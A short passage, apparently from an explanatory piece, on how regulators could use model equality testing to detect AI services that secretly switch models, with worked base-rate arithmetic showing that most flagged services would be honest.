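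Regulators would still benefit from outside tests because they can't inspect every company. Suppose a regulator ran model equality testing on 1,000 services, 50 of which had secretly switched. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, the regulator would catch about 41 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 44 honest services. More than half of the flagged services would be honest, so a positive test would justify a request for invoices and release records but not a fine.
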